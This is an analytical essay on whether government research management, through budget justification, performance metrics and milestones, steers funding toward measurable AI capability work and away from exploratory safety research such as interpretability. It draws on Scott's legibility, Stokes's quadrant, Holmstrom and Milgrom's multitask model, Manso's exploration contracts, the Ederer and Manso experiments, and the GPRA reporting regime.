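# Does Government Research Management Disfavor Exploratory AI Safety Work?

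## The claim and the terms it depends on

Governments track the research they fund with a few administrative tools. An agency tells the legislature what last year's money bought and what next year's will buy. It judges programs by numerical performance metrics and holds projects to milestones, which are results promised by a date. Each tool works only if someone outside the research can check the result. The claim is that, in a state that runs or funds frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), this need for checkable results would draw money and people toward larger training runs and higher test scores, and away from open-ended safety research.

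An official might have to report on two teams at the end of a year. One team finished a larger training run than last year's, and the new model scored higher on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. The other team works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. It spent the year trying to work out what one pattern of internal activity means, and it ruled out two ideas. The official can describe the first team's year in one line with two numbers, which any legislator can follow. Describing the second team's year takes a page, and even a reader who knows the field may struggle to say whether ruling out two ideas made it a good one. Either team may have done the more valuable work. The higher score may mean little while the ruled-out ideas save other groups a lot of time, or the score may matter and the ruled-out ideas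 may help no one.

### What legibility means

This difference is one of legibility, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. His *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how officials make forests, surnames, land holdings and cities "legible" to a distant government. For research, legibility is how easily an administrator far from the work can see, count and compare it.

Scott's opening example is German scientific forestry. Officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady revenue from timber and firewood, so they needed to know how much wood they had. Their accounts left out the fodder, game, resin and other things that villagers lived on. In one survey Scott describes, assistants carried nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and drove the matching nail into every trunk in a plot. They then subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get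 an inventory. In time, foresters began to plant forests that suited the inventory. A 1999 review of Scott's book by the economist J. Bradford DeLong describes large single-crop forests of Norway spruce and Scotch pine. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second did not, because clearing away undergrowth and dead wood had disrupted the processes that fed the soil. Scott quotes a German forester who put the loss of production at 20 to 30 percent.

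The officials first recorded only what they cared about and could count, and the foresters later changed the forest to fit the record. Research management can repeat both steps. A crude annual report on an interpretability team does little harm if nobody acts on it, but it does harm when the team knows that its renewal depends on the report and chooses next year's project to look good in it. Economists have modelled this incentive formally. DeLong was struck by how close Scott's conclusions came to those of the Austrian economists, who argued that central planners cannot gather what people on the spot know. This applies to research too, because the few people who were working on a problem are usually best placed to say whether a dead end was worth reaching.

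The forestry example also fits research badly in other ways. Researchers, unlike trees, write grant proposals, and they can often describe the same exploratory project in whatever vocabulary a funder likes without changing it much. Research agencies can also use expert review, in which specialists judge qualities that are hard to count, so administrators need not rely on the numbers. But the damage could be harder to notice in research. The state wanted timber, so the harm to its forests eventually appeared in the quantity officials were already counting. A government that neglected alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, could see its benchmark scores rise every year and get no such warning. Scott also did not blame legibility alone for the disasters in his book. He thought they also required an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing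 to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist.

Legibility is often useful because funders need it to catch fraud and stagnation. The claim against government is therefore only that it has a legibility bias, meaning that it directs more money or effort toward work with easily reported results than the value of that work justifies. This bias is hard to prove because it depends on what the work is worth. If a larger training run was the better use of the money, an official who favored it was not biased, even if its results were also easier to report. Anyone alleging bias needs an estimate of value that does not come from the reported results.

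### Research for understanding and research for use

American science policy has had its own terms for this problem since 1945, when Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led the country's wartime research, delivered *Science, the Endless Frontier* (reissued by the US National Science Foundation; NSF, 2023). Basic research, Bush wrote, "is performed without thought of practical ends" and yields general knowledge of nature. He was confident that some of it would prove highly useful, but clear that nobody could predict the result of any one investigation. A funder who believes him can expect a return from a large portfolio, but cannot sensibly ask the researchers on a single project to promise a discovery by a set date.

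A committee under Isaiah Bowman, president of Johns Hopkins University, set out the consequence for research management in a study that Bush appended to his report. The study described a "perverse law": under pressure for immediate results, and without deliberate policies to prevent it, "applied research invariably drives out pure." The modern claim about AI safety is similar, but it is easy to leave out the committee's two conditions, pressure for quick results and a lack of protection for pure research. The committee's evidence was thin. Its figures in the NSF edition show that between 1930 and 1940 industrial research doubled and government research grew by 200 percent, while research in universities and colleges grew by half and the endowed institutes, which mostly did pure research, shrank by nearly 15 percent. These figures fit the law, but they would fit equally well if governments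 and firms had simply wanted more applications.

The committee also defined a category that later debate has mostly forgotten, "background research", which covered maps, physical constants, and standards for drugs and X-ray therapy. An agency can plan and staff this work because its aims and methods are reasonably clear before anyone starts. The committee called the federal Bureau of Standards an excellent example of how to do this. That bureau is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of what CAISI's field calls safety work also has deliverables that someone can name in advance, such as a test suite, a red-team exercise (a planned attempt to make a system misbehave) or a verified software component. Such work is specified safety research. Exploratory safety research is work whose useful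 result nobody can specify in advance, and it includes much of interpretability and alignment theory.

Exploratory safety research does not fit Bush's description of basic research, because the people who do it have a practical end in mind. The political scientist Donald Stokes addressed this difficulty in his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) and set out the core of the argument in a shorter piece, *Completing the Bush Model*. His main example is Louis Pasteur, who wanted to understand disease and fermentation at the most fundamental level and also to save silkworms, cattle, wine and people with rabies. On a single line running from basic to applied, Pasteur belongs at both ends. Stokes concluded that the line was a mistake and replaced it with two questions, whether the work seeks fundamental understanding and whether a practical use guides it.

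| | No practical use in view | A practical use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Left unnamed by Stokes, though not empty | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Exploratory safety research belongs with Pasteur. Interpretability research also resembles the work of the chemist Irving Langmuir, another of Stokes's cases, because both study objects that exist only because engineers built them. Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, which scientists had never seen until the technology produced them. He won a Nobel Prize for explaining their physics, and his work laid the basis for the firm's patents. A training run aimed at a target score belongs with Edison, as does most specified safety research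 that isn't background research in the Bowman committee's sense.

Edison's work also shows how a fixed goal can keep a researcher from pursuing an unexpected finding. While heating a filament in a vacuum, he noticed an odd effect, recorded it in his notebook and went back to the race for commercial lighting. Stokes cites the historian Nathan Rosenberg's remark that Edison might have shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had followed up on the effect.

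Mission-directed research is research that an agency chooses because it serves the agency's stated purpose, such as defense or energy. The term refers to the reason for the funding and can cover any kind of research. Stokes reports that the Office of Naval Research had supported four in every five papers presented at an American Physical Society meeting in 1948. A military sponsor was paying for a large part of American physics, much of it basic. So a government AI project with a security mission would not necessarily underfund exploratory work. Whether it did would depend on how its managers judged that work from year to year.

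### Three comparisons

The claim that government management disfavors exploratory safety research runs together three comparisons, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

1. Capability work gains over safety work. Capability work here means research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more.
2. Specified safety research gains over exploratory safety research.
3. Government management is worse in these respects than company management.

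A government could spend heavily on computing power and underfund all safety work equally, which would make the first comparison true and the second false. It could also fund safety generously but put nearly all of the money into test suites and red-team exercises. That outcome is harder to notice because the "AI safety" budget would look large.

The comparison with companies can fail even if government does badly on the other two, since companies may do as badly or worse. Bush expected them to, writing that industry works under preconceived goals and constant commercial pressure. The Bowman committee estimated that before the war industry gave about 5 percent of its research budget to pure research, against about 15 percent for government and 70 percent for universities and endowed institutes. Firms had still not found a way to quantify basic research by 1998, when company representatives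 told a workshop for the National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) that they relied on the judgment of people who knew the research. They funded it because they thought it paid off over time. The report dealt with a new US law requiring agencies to set annual performance targets. Under that law, agencies with targeted long-term goals generally broke them into milestones reachable within two years, while agencies seeking broad advances in knowledge did not use milestones. The use of milestones may therefore depend more on the kind of goal than on whether government or a company owns the laboratory.

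Governments may have another reason to favor capability work in the first comparison: they want capability, for military or economic reasons. If so, they would favor it even if safety results were as easy to count as benchmark points. The opening example cannot distinguish this motive from legibility bias, because in either case a government would favor the training run over the interpretability team. Two other kinds of work can distinguish the two explanations.

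| Kind of work | If legibility steers the money | If a wish for capability steers it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run with a target score | Gains | Gains |
| Open-ended research on new AI methods | Loses | Gains |
| Specified safety research | Gains | Loses |
| Exploratory safety research | Loses | Loses |

If a government funds speculative work on new architectures while cutting its testing programs, it wants capability. Legibility bias is a much likelier explanation when a government funds tests and standards but passes over all speculative work. Governments may well have both motives, in which case the middle rows will be hard to interpret. Funders may also pass over exploratory safety research for reasons other than legibility, such as doubts about its merits or a shortage of people able to do it.

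### State control of frontier AI in 2026

The question matters in practice because serious people want governments to run a frontier AI project but disagree about its form. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. A few months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2," a phrase that *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) quotes in a critique of nuclear analogies. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell 2025) instead proposes a public, civilian and broad program modeled on Apollo. It estimates that either historical program would cost about $100 billion a year at today's scale. Its proposal would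 spend heavily on "evidence-based" safety research and "measurably effective" civilian applications, wording that suits work specified in advance. It would also fund technical approaches that private investors neglect, which leaves some room for exploration. The choice of template affects how research is managed. The Bowman committee thought that war lends itself to central planning because its immediate ends are so rigidly prescribed, and it warned against carrying wartime methods over to pure science in peacetime. Others disagree about ownership. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) calls for the state to take over the firms, while the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer 2026) opposes both government ownership and government control.

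The US government has meanwhile gained leverage over private AI developers without owning them. An executive order of June 2026 relies on companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, argues that the order lays the groundwork for a workable regime but that the administration failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order is more powerful than the word "voluntary" suggests, because it rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, was calling the arrangement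 de facto licensing. The administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. This power applies to the release of finished models and does not give officials control of a company's research agenda, so the evidence on how governments manage exploratory work has to come from research that governments fund, including AI safety programs such as AI Forge and the UK Alignment Project.

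## Why rewarding measurable results draws effort away from the rest

Economists study funders and teams with principal-agent models, in which a principal (here a funder) pays an agent (here a research team) whose effort it cannot observe directly. In early versions, the agent had a single task, so a stronger reward led to more work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an agent with several tasks, where a reward also changes how the agent divides its attention among them.

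Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents could be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide basic-skills test to improve her own rating.

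Officials who manage government research reward a team by renewing its funding, giving it more staff or computing time, or promoting its leader, and seldom by paying a cash bonus. The model applies to all of these rewards, as long as the team wants them and gets more of them when its measured results improve.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Suppose a team has two tasks, raising a model's benchmark score and working out why the model behaves as it does. The funder can measure only the first. The numbers in this example are invented, but the structure is Holmstrom and Milgrom's. People enjoy their work up to a point, so the team freely gives 10 units of effort and doesn't mind how the funder asks it to split them. Effort beyond 10 units is a burden to the team equal to half the square of the excess, so 2 extra units are a burden of 2 and 4 extra units are a burden of 8. The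 value to the funder is the square root of the product of the two efforts.

Under flat pay, the team puts in 10 units of effort and splits them evenly, as the funder asks. The value is the square root of 5 × 5, which is 5.

Now the funder adds a bonus of 2 for each unit of effort on the measured task. At an excess of *e* units, the team must be paid *e* per unit to work a little more, so it stops at an excess of 2, or 12 units in total. It would lose a bonus of 2 for each unit it spent on the unmeasured task, so it spends all 12 on the measured one. The value is the square root of 12 × 0, which is 0, even though the team works harder and the funder pays 24 in bonuses.

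| Arrangement | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Value | Cost of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 on the measured task | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bonus of 0.5 on both tasks, if the funder could measure both | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 0.125 |

The last row shows the best the funder could do if it measured both tasks perfectly, which beats flat pay by only 0.125 after subtracting the cost of the extra effort. So in this example, a funder loses very little by giving up on rewards but loses everything by rewarding only the task it can measure. A tiny bonus would do as much damage as a large one, because the team has no preference of its own between the tasks.

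The total loss also depends on the assumption that the work is worthless if either task gets no effort. If the two tasks were interchangeable, with each unit of effort worth half a unit of value, a bonus of 0.5 on the measured task alone would do as well as the arrangement in the last row of the table. The case against the bonus is therefore most convincing to someone who already thinks the unmeasured work is essential. An official who doubts that interpretability contributes much to a usable AI system could accept every step of the model and still pay for benchmark points.

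Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases, in which the team does some of both tasks. Call the value of one more unit of measured effort B₁ and the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort B₂. Let *d* be the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. The best bonus is then

(B₁ − *d* × B₂) / (1 + *r* × *v* × *k*)

where *r* is the team's dislike of risk, *v* is the variance of the measurement error, and *k* is how steeply the cost of measured effort rises. The top line is the value the funder gains minus the value it loses elsewhere. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable and one fully displaces the other, it comes to zero and the best bonus is no bonus. A better measure of the first task cannot change that, because accuracy affects only the bottom line.

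The model fits some ordinary facts about business. Contracts for commercial building often reward finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling rarely do, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work, so rewarding speed is less risky for them. They also cite a study of electronics firms by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. None of this evidence comes from research laboratories, and the examples have other possible explanations. For instance, remodelling contracts may omit rewards for punctuality because a homeowner who keeps changing the design would make any deadline void.

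### When a first failure ends the funding

The multitask model leaves out an important feature of research, that nobody knows at the start whether a new approach will work. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this uncertainty. An agent works for two periods and succeeds or fails in each. It can use a known method in both periods, which Manso calls exploitation, or start with an untested one, which he calls exploration.

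Suppose a team can use a known method, which has a 50% chance of success, or try a new one. The new method is equally likely to be good, with an 80% chance of success, or useless, with no chance. The first attempt with it therefore has a 40% chance of success, which is worse than the known method. But one success proves that the new method is good, and the team can then use it again with an 80% chance of success. After a failure, the team goes back to the known method.

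| Expected successes | Known method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second period, following a success | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Second period, following a failure | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Total if funding ends after a first failure | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exploring is slightly better if the team can count on funding for both periods. If the funder ends support after a first failure, the third row no longer applies to either method. Exploring loses more because it fails more often at the start, so the other method becomes the better choice.

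The team and the funder now want different things. A funder that cuts off a failed team can give the second period's money to another team with the known method, so the third row still counts for the funder, and exploring is still worth 1.02 to it. For the team, exploring is worth 0.72 and the known method 0.75, so it chooses the known method. The threat to the team's funding is enough to change its choice, even if nobody undervalues exploration or wants benchmark scores for their own sake.

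The example shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because the two options are nearly equal. With these success rates, the cut-off changes the team's choice only if the chance that the new method is good lies between about 48 and 52 percent. The result also depends on the short horizon. If the team has a third period, with funding still ending after any failure, a good method has more time to make up for the risk of trying it. Exploring is then the better choice again, with 0.4 + 0.32 + 0.256 = 0.976 expected successes against 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875.

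In Manso's full model, the team can also shirk, and exploring may take more effort than repeating what it knows. The funder sees only successes and failures, so it has to choose rewards that make the team prefer the kind of work it wants. It can get exploitation by paying for each success as it comes. To get exploration, it should pay nothing for an early success, because the known method is more likely to produce one. It should pay for success in the second period, and most of all for two successes in a row. When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract in the model even includes a payment for early failure, because failure is then a better sign than two successes that the team tried something new. The example above doesn't need that payment, because an explorer is 1.28 times as likely as an exploiter to succeed twice (0.32 against 0.25) but only 1.2 times as likely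 to fail at first (0.6 against 0.5).

Manso's results are consistent with reviewing research early. An explorer needs to know whether the first attempt worked, and in the model a funder with better information than the team must share it. The threat of ending a project discourages exploration when the team's main temptation is to fall back on the known method, but it helps when the main temptation is to do nothing. Its effect on exploratory safety research therefore depends partly on which of these a government has more reason to fear.

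### A laboratory test

Ederer and Manso tested these predictions in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) with 379 participants, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, a participant chose a location, a price, a colour, and the sugar and lemon content, then learned the profit and got one hint from customers. A letter from the "previous manager" recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district, which was a decent strategy. The manager admitted never having tried another location. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school, but moving there raised profit only if the participant also changed several other things at once.

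Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. They counted how many participants were at the school in the final period and how often participants left the business district in the first ten periods.

| Pay scheme | Participants | At the best location at the end | Choices outside the starting location, periods 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage: 50 francs a period | 51 | 60% | 60% |
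| Performance pay: half of all profits | 46 | 40% | 51% |
| Exploration pay: half of profits from the last 10 periods only | 47 | 80% | 82% |
| Exploration pay, but the game ends after period 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 45% | 47% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone stopped early | 78 | 65% | 59% |

Exploration pay clearly beat both a fixed wage and performance pay. It also produced the highest average profit, 111 francs a period against 102 and 96, even though these participants earned less than the others on average. Although ten of their periods were unpaid, they spent roughly 30 seconds on each decision, about as long as people on performance pay, while people on a fixed wage spent 24.

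People on a fixed wage were more likely to find the school than those on performance pay, as psychologists who distrust incentives would expect, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The fixed wage removed the penalty for exploring, but it also removed a reason to explore well, and people on it searched less carefully. Only 55 percent kept a proper record of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those on exploration pay.

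The termination results are the closest to a funder's decision to stop a project, but they need careful interpretation. The final-period figures leave out participants whose game ended early (13 of 71 under the plain threat and 21 of 78 with the payout). When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at the location choice after ten periods, the threat still reduced success compared with exploration pay, though only marginally when it came with a payout. The benefit of the payout was no longer statistically significant. They also chose a threshold that participants could reach by staying in the business district. A threshold that only explorers could reach would have given people a reason to move.

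Ederer and Manso also tested whether the pay scheme had worked as a hint, since people offered exploration pay might guess that there was something to find. They showed 70 other participants both schemes and had each roll a die to determine which scheme they got. The gap remained. Of those on exploration pay, 69 percent ended at the best location, compared with 39 percent of those on performance pay.

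A second experiment, with 30 people, was close to the worked example above. Participants could prospect on a mountain that paid out half the time or on one that either always paid out or never did. When the second mountain had a 35 percent chance of always paying out, 9 of the 30 tried it first under performance pay and 24 did under exploration pay. When the chance was only 5 percent, performance pay gave the principal a higher expected profit, about 76 units against 59 under exploration pay, where 17 of the 30 stayed at home in the first period. Pay that tolerates failure is worthwhile only when the unexplored option has a reasonable chance of being good.

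Both experiments support Manso's account of how cautious behavior arises, at least over an hour with small sums of money. But rewarding late success was much easier in the experiments than it is in safety research, because profit was visible in every period and all the work was measured. A government could use exploration pay for work on a new training method, whose benefits would eventually show up in a model's performance, but it might still not know after ten years which alignment theory team to reward.

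### What an overseer can see

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government work by this difficulty in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He asked whether an overseer can observe an agency's outputs (the work it does and the things it produces) and whether anyone can observe its outcomes (the effects of that work on the world). The answers give four kinds of agency. Tavich (2017), in *Social Sector Productivity*, applied the scheme to tasks within New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, and her examples make it easier to understand. Neither she nor Wilson discusses AI teams, so the last column extends the scheme beyond what they wrote.

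| Wilson's type | Outputs visible? | Outcomes visible? | Tavich's example | AI team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people | Training-run team |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Data and policy advice | Evaluation team |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work | None of the three, in the usual case |
| Coping | No | No | Child protection social work | Interpretability team |

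A training-run team fits the production type because an official can see that the run finished and that the score went up. An evaluation team fits the procedural type. It can list the models it tested and the reports it delivered, but its purpose is to prevent harm, and nobody can easily count accidents that didn't happen. In *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, Resh and Cho (2020) coded more than 20,000 objectives of US federal agencies. To judge whether an outcome was observable, they asked whether an agency's own activities could account for meeting the objective, or whether it depended on other actors and outside conditions. An evaluation team does badly on that test because a developer has to act on its warnings before anyone is safer.

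An interpretability team does badly on both questions. An official can count its papers but can't tell much from the count about whether the team is choosing good ideas or dropping bad ones at the right time. The team's intended outcome, a reliable understanding of what a model is doing, is also hard to confirm from outside. But if the team built a tool that found faults other people had deliberately planted in a model, an official could see that the tool worked without following the research behind it, and the team would move into the craft type.

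These positions also depend on what counts as an outcome. Tavich separates intermediate outcomes, which arrive sooner and are easier to see, from a task's final effect. A benchmark score is at best an intermediate outcome. If the state wants economic growth or military advantage, the training-run team's contribution is far harder to isolate, and that team starts to look procedural too. It has an advantage over the interpretability team partly because officials accept its intermediate outcome as a substitute for the final one. Tavich found other tasks that fit more than one type, and Wilson himself advised using the scheme with caution.

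Sorting agencies into types is also different from predicting how anyone will manage them, as Carpenter (2020) notes in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*. An overseer could recognise that a team is the coping type and judge it accordingly, but New Zealand's experience suggests that this doesn't happen automatically. According to Tavich, the country's Public Finance Act of 1989 treats every government organisation as though it did production work, with observable outputs and outcomes.

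An overseer who cannot reward results may impose rules instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that an employer can let salespeople on commission run personal errands during office hours, because each hour away reduces their pay. An official on a fixed wage loses no pay by staying away, so the employer restricts what the official may do. They conclude that rigid bureaucratic rules can be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. An interpretability team under such rules could have secure funding but little freedom to follow ideas outside its approved plan, which would limit exploration even if no benchmark were used.

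### Where the models do not predict bias

Some researchers care about the unmeasured work for its own sake. Suppose the team in the first example has 10 units of effort to divide and gets satisfaction worth 4 from each unit of value it creates. A bonus of 2 on the measured task then moves its effort from 5 units on each task to about 7.2 on the measured task and 2.8 on the other, and the value falls from 5 to about 4.5. Without that satisfaction, the value would fall to 0. People who chose interpretability over better-paid work on larger models probably have motives of this kind. These motives help keep a team working on unmeasured tasks, but an official who doesn't share them can still cut its budget.

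The prediction can also reverse if the tasks are complementary, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. The quantity *d* in the formula is then negative, and rewarding the measured task also increases unmeasured work. For example, engineers who had to understand a model's internals to fix a failing training run would learn some interpretability along the way. The reversal requires the work itself to get easier. It isn't enough for the two tasks to be more valuable together, because in the first example the value was zero without both, and the team still abandoned the unmeasured task. How often capability and safety research make each other easier is an empirical question.

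Assigning measurable and hard-to-measure work to separate teams removes the conflict within each team. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two identical workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger rewards and more work for the first. A benchmark bonus for a training-run team doesn't distract an interpretability team that isn't eligible for it. They warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. An official must also divide the money between the teams, and if that official's career depends on measured results, the official has the same incentive to favor measurable work, unless a separate budget removes that decision.

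The most serious limit on the argument is that the funder in these models knows that the unmeasured work matters. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the funder chooses flat pay for that reason. Holmstrom and Milgrom built the model partly to explain why real employers use so little incentive pay, which suggests that many organisations already avoid the mistake of tying pay to measurable results. The model therefore predicts a bias toward measurable work only with an added premise, such as an official who forgets the unmeasured work or a legislature that insists on rewarding what it can check. The model gives no reason to think that premise is truer of governments than of companies.

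Knowledge may still not be enough for exploratory work. In Manso's model, a funder may sincerely want exploration but find it cheaper to stop paying after a first attempt fails. A team that foresees this will not believe a promise of patience unless something binds the funder to it. Manso proved that when exploring requires enough effort relative to the known method, no series of one-period contracts can get the team to explore, whatever payments the funder sets. For the known method, a series of one-period contracts works just as well as a single long-term contract.

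## Budget justification and annual performance targets

Rewarding measured work does the most harm when funders insist on results that an outsider can check. The US Congress put this kind of demand into law in 1993 with the Government Performance and Results Act (GPRA), which required federal agencies, including research agencies, to set annual targets and report whether they had met them.

According to the National Academies' *Implementing the Government Performance and Results Act for Research* (2001), the law requires three documents. A strategic plan sets an agency's goals for at least five years. A performance plan accompanies each annual budget and lists goals for that fiscal year in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form." A performance report then compares the results with the goals. These requirements are harder to meet for an agency that funds basic research than for one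 that builds highways, because the research agency usually doesn't know in advance what its spending will produce.

### A research line in the budget cycle

Suppose a program manager at a federal research agency wants money for an interpretability team in fiscal year 2028, which runs from October 2027 to September 2028. On the normal calendar, the request goes through these steps.

| When | What happens | What the manager supplies |
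|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2026 | The agency drafts its request | A goal that fits the strategic plan, and a target for fiscal 2028 |
| September 2026 | The request goes to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office | Costs, targets and recent results |
| Late November 2026 | OMB sends back its decisions | A revised amount and often a revised target |
| February 2027 | The president's budget goes to Congress with the agency's justification and performance plan | A page or less of text |
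| Spring to autumn 2027 | Committees in Congress decide on the money | Answers to their questions |
| October 2027 to September 2028 | The team does the work | Progress reports |
| Early 2029 | The agency publishes its performance report | The result, set against the target from 2026 |

In practice, the budget calendar often slips. Zhang (2026) reported in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* that Congress began fiscal 2027 with a stopgap bill that lasts until December 11, 2026. But even on schedule, the manager sets a target more than two years before the work ends, and has to set the next two years' targets before knowing how the first one turned out. At a National Academies workshop in December 2000, a National Science Foundation official complained that the agency was expected to write its plan for 2003 before it had written its report for 2000.

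A team planning a large training run can set annual targets more easily than a team doing exploratory safety work. It can promise an amount of computing power, a completion date and a benchmark score. The score is the weakest target, because AI systems improve so quickly that a benchmark chosen in 2026 might be too easy to be worth reporting by 2028.

An agency can still justify interpretability research in a budget document. DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, gives each program in its budget a title, a short description, the amounts for three fiscal years, and lists of accomplishments and plans. The budget entry for its Explainable AI program, which started in 2017, promised machine-learning models that people could understand and that would still perform well. Researchers could check performance on a test set, but they had to run experiments with users to check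 whether people understood the models. The program got its funding by making understanding testable. This approach suits a team that already knows what kind of explanation it wants to build, but it would not help a team still trying to find out what there is to explain.

Annual targets also make it harder to change direction. Participants at the 2000 workshop described a researcher who sets a measurable goal in January, then finds a more promising direction in July and switches to it. This is good for the research, but the researcher gets a low "GPRA grade" for the year because the old goal is no longer meaningful. An agency has the same problem on a larger scale if it commits all its money to defined goals at the start of the year, leaving nothing for opportunities that arise mid-year.

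How much of this pressure reaches a research team depends on how finely the agency divides its reporting. The Department of Energy told the workshop that congressional appropriators had instructed it to drop its high-level goals and attach performance measures to individual budget items of $2 million to $3 million. An item of that size might pay for only one or two research groups, so the measure would in effect apply to those groups directly. NSF, by contrast, reported on nearly all its projects as a single portfolio, which protected individual researchers but irritated people in Congress. One participant said that some committees did not use the GPRA documents when agencies combined so much of their research, because nobody could tell which programs existed or what they were for.

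### Expert review in place of annual outcomes

When the National Academies studied the law in 1999, they rejected two opposing views they had heard. One was that agencies should be able to measure the useful outcomes of all research every year, including basic research. The other was that this was impossible for basic research, and that agencies could only produce something that looked like a measurement, such as a list of the year's top 100 discoveries.

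They recommended annual tracking for applied research. If the Department of Energy wanted cheaper solar power, for example, it could set milestones for the cost of solar cells and check them each year. They said the practical outcomes of basic research could be seen only in hindsight. Physicists studying atomic structure before the Second World War contributed to the Global Positioning System, but a review of any one year of their work would have given no hint of it.

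The Academies thought that agencies could still judge basic research while it was going on by asking experts about three things:

- **Quality:** how good the work is compared with other work in the field, as judged by specialists.
- **Relevance:** whether the subject matters to the agency's mission, as judged by specialists together with likely users.
- **Leadership:** whether the work is at the forefront internationally, as judged by a panel from several countries.

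These qualities change slowly, so an agency could do a full review every few years and satisfy the annual requirement with small updates in between. The 2001 report gave the example of a program looking for a material that superconducts at room temperature. In its first year, the program might report that it had asked for proposals, judged them and funded the best. It would report research results in the middle years and their interpretation at the end. The program might also show that no such material can exist, which the National Academies considered valuable because it would save others from a futile search. By the same reasoning, an agency could credit an interpretability team that ruled out two ideas.

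This approach needs reviewers who know the field but are independent of the program under review. Physics has plenty, but a small, young field such as alignment theory has fewer, and many of the people who understand a team's work well are its collaborators, former students or rivals. Whether a program leads its field is also less informative when specialists disagree about which approaches are worth pursuing.

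The National Academies warned that the ease of measuring applied work could bias an agency's whole program toward it. At a 1998 workshop on the plans of ten agencies, they found that the plans tended to emphasize short-term applied research, and some participants feared that funding would shift the same way. But this emphasis doesn't show that agencies moved money into applied research, because an agency might put its most presentable work in the plan and leave its spending unchanged.

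The Defense Department had about 400 technology objectives, each with a named advance, an expected date, a benefit and a cost. Panels of 10 to 12 experts, two-thirds of them from outside the department, rated progress on each objective green, yellow or red. The department told the National Academies that 96 percent were green in the most recent year. The research may have been going that well, or managers may have chosen objectives they expected to meet. Either way, ratings that are almost all green give little help in choosing between projects. One laser system for detecting chemicals got a yellow partly because its written objective did not match what the researchers were doing.

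The department justified its basic research by citing past successes, such as night vision and the Global Positioning System, rather than by predicting results. It acknowledged that these examples could build support for basic research in general but could not show that any current project would prove useful. They would be little help to a manager defending one interpretability team when budgets are tight.

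GPRA lets an agency replace numerical goals with an "alternative form" if OMB approves, but several of the agencies with the most serious complaints had not made full use of this option. A representative of Congress's audit office told the 2000 workshop that the law was more flexible than agencies recognized. The paperwork was also time-consuming, and one representative unofficially estimated that some middle- and high-level officials spent between a quarter and a third of their time on it.

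### Ratings from the budget office

GPRA required reports but not grades. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration added grades with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), a questionnaire that OMB used to score individual programs on their purpose, planning, management and results. Results counted for half the score. Ratings ranged from "effective" to "ineffective," and programs without acceptable measures were labeled "results not demonstrated." PART looks like a severe test for research that cannot promise results.

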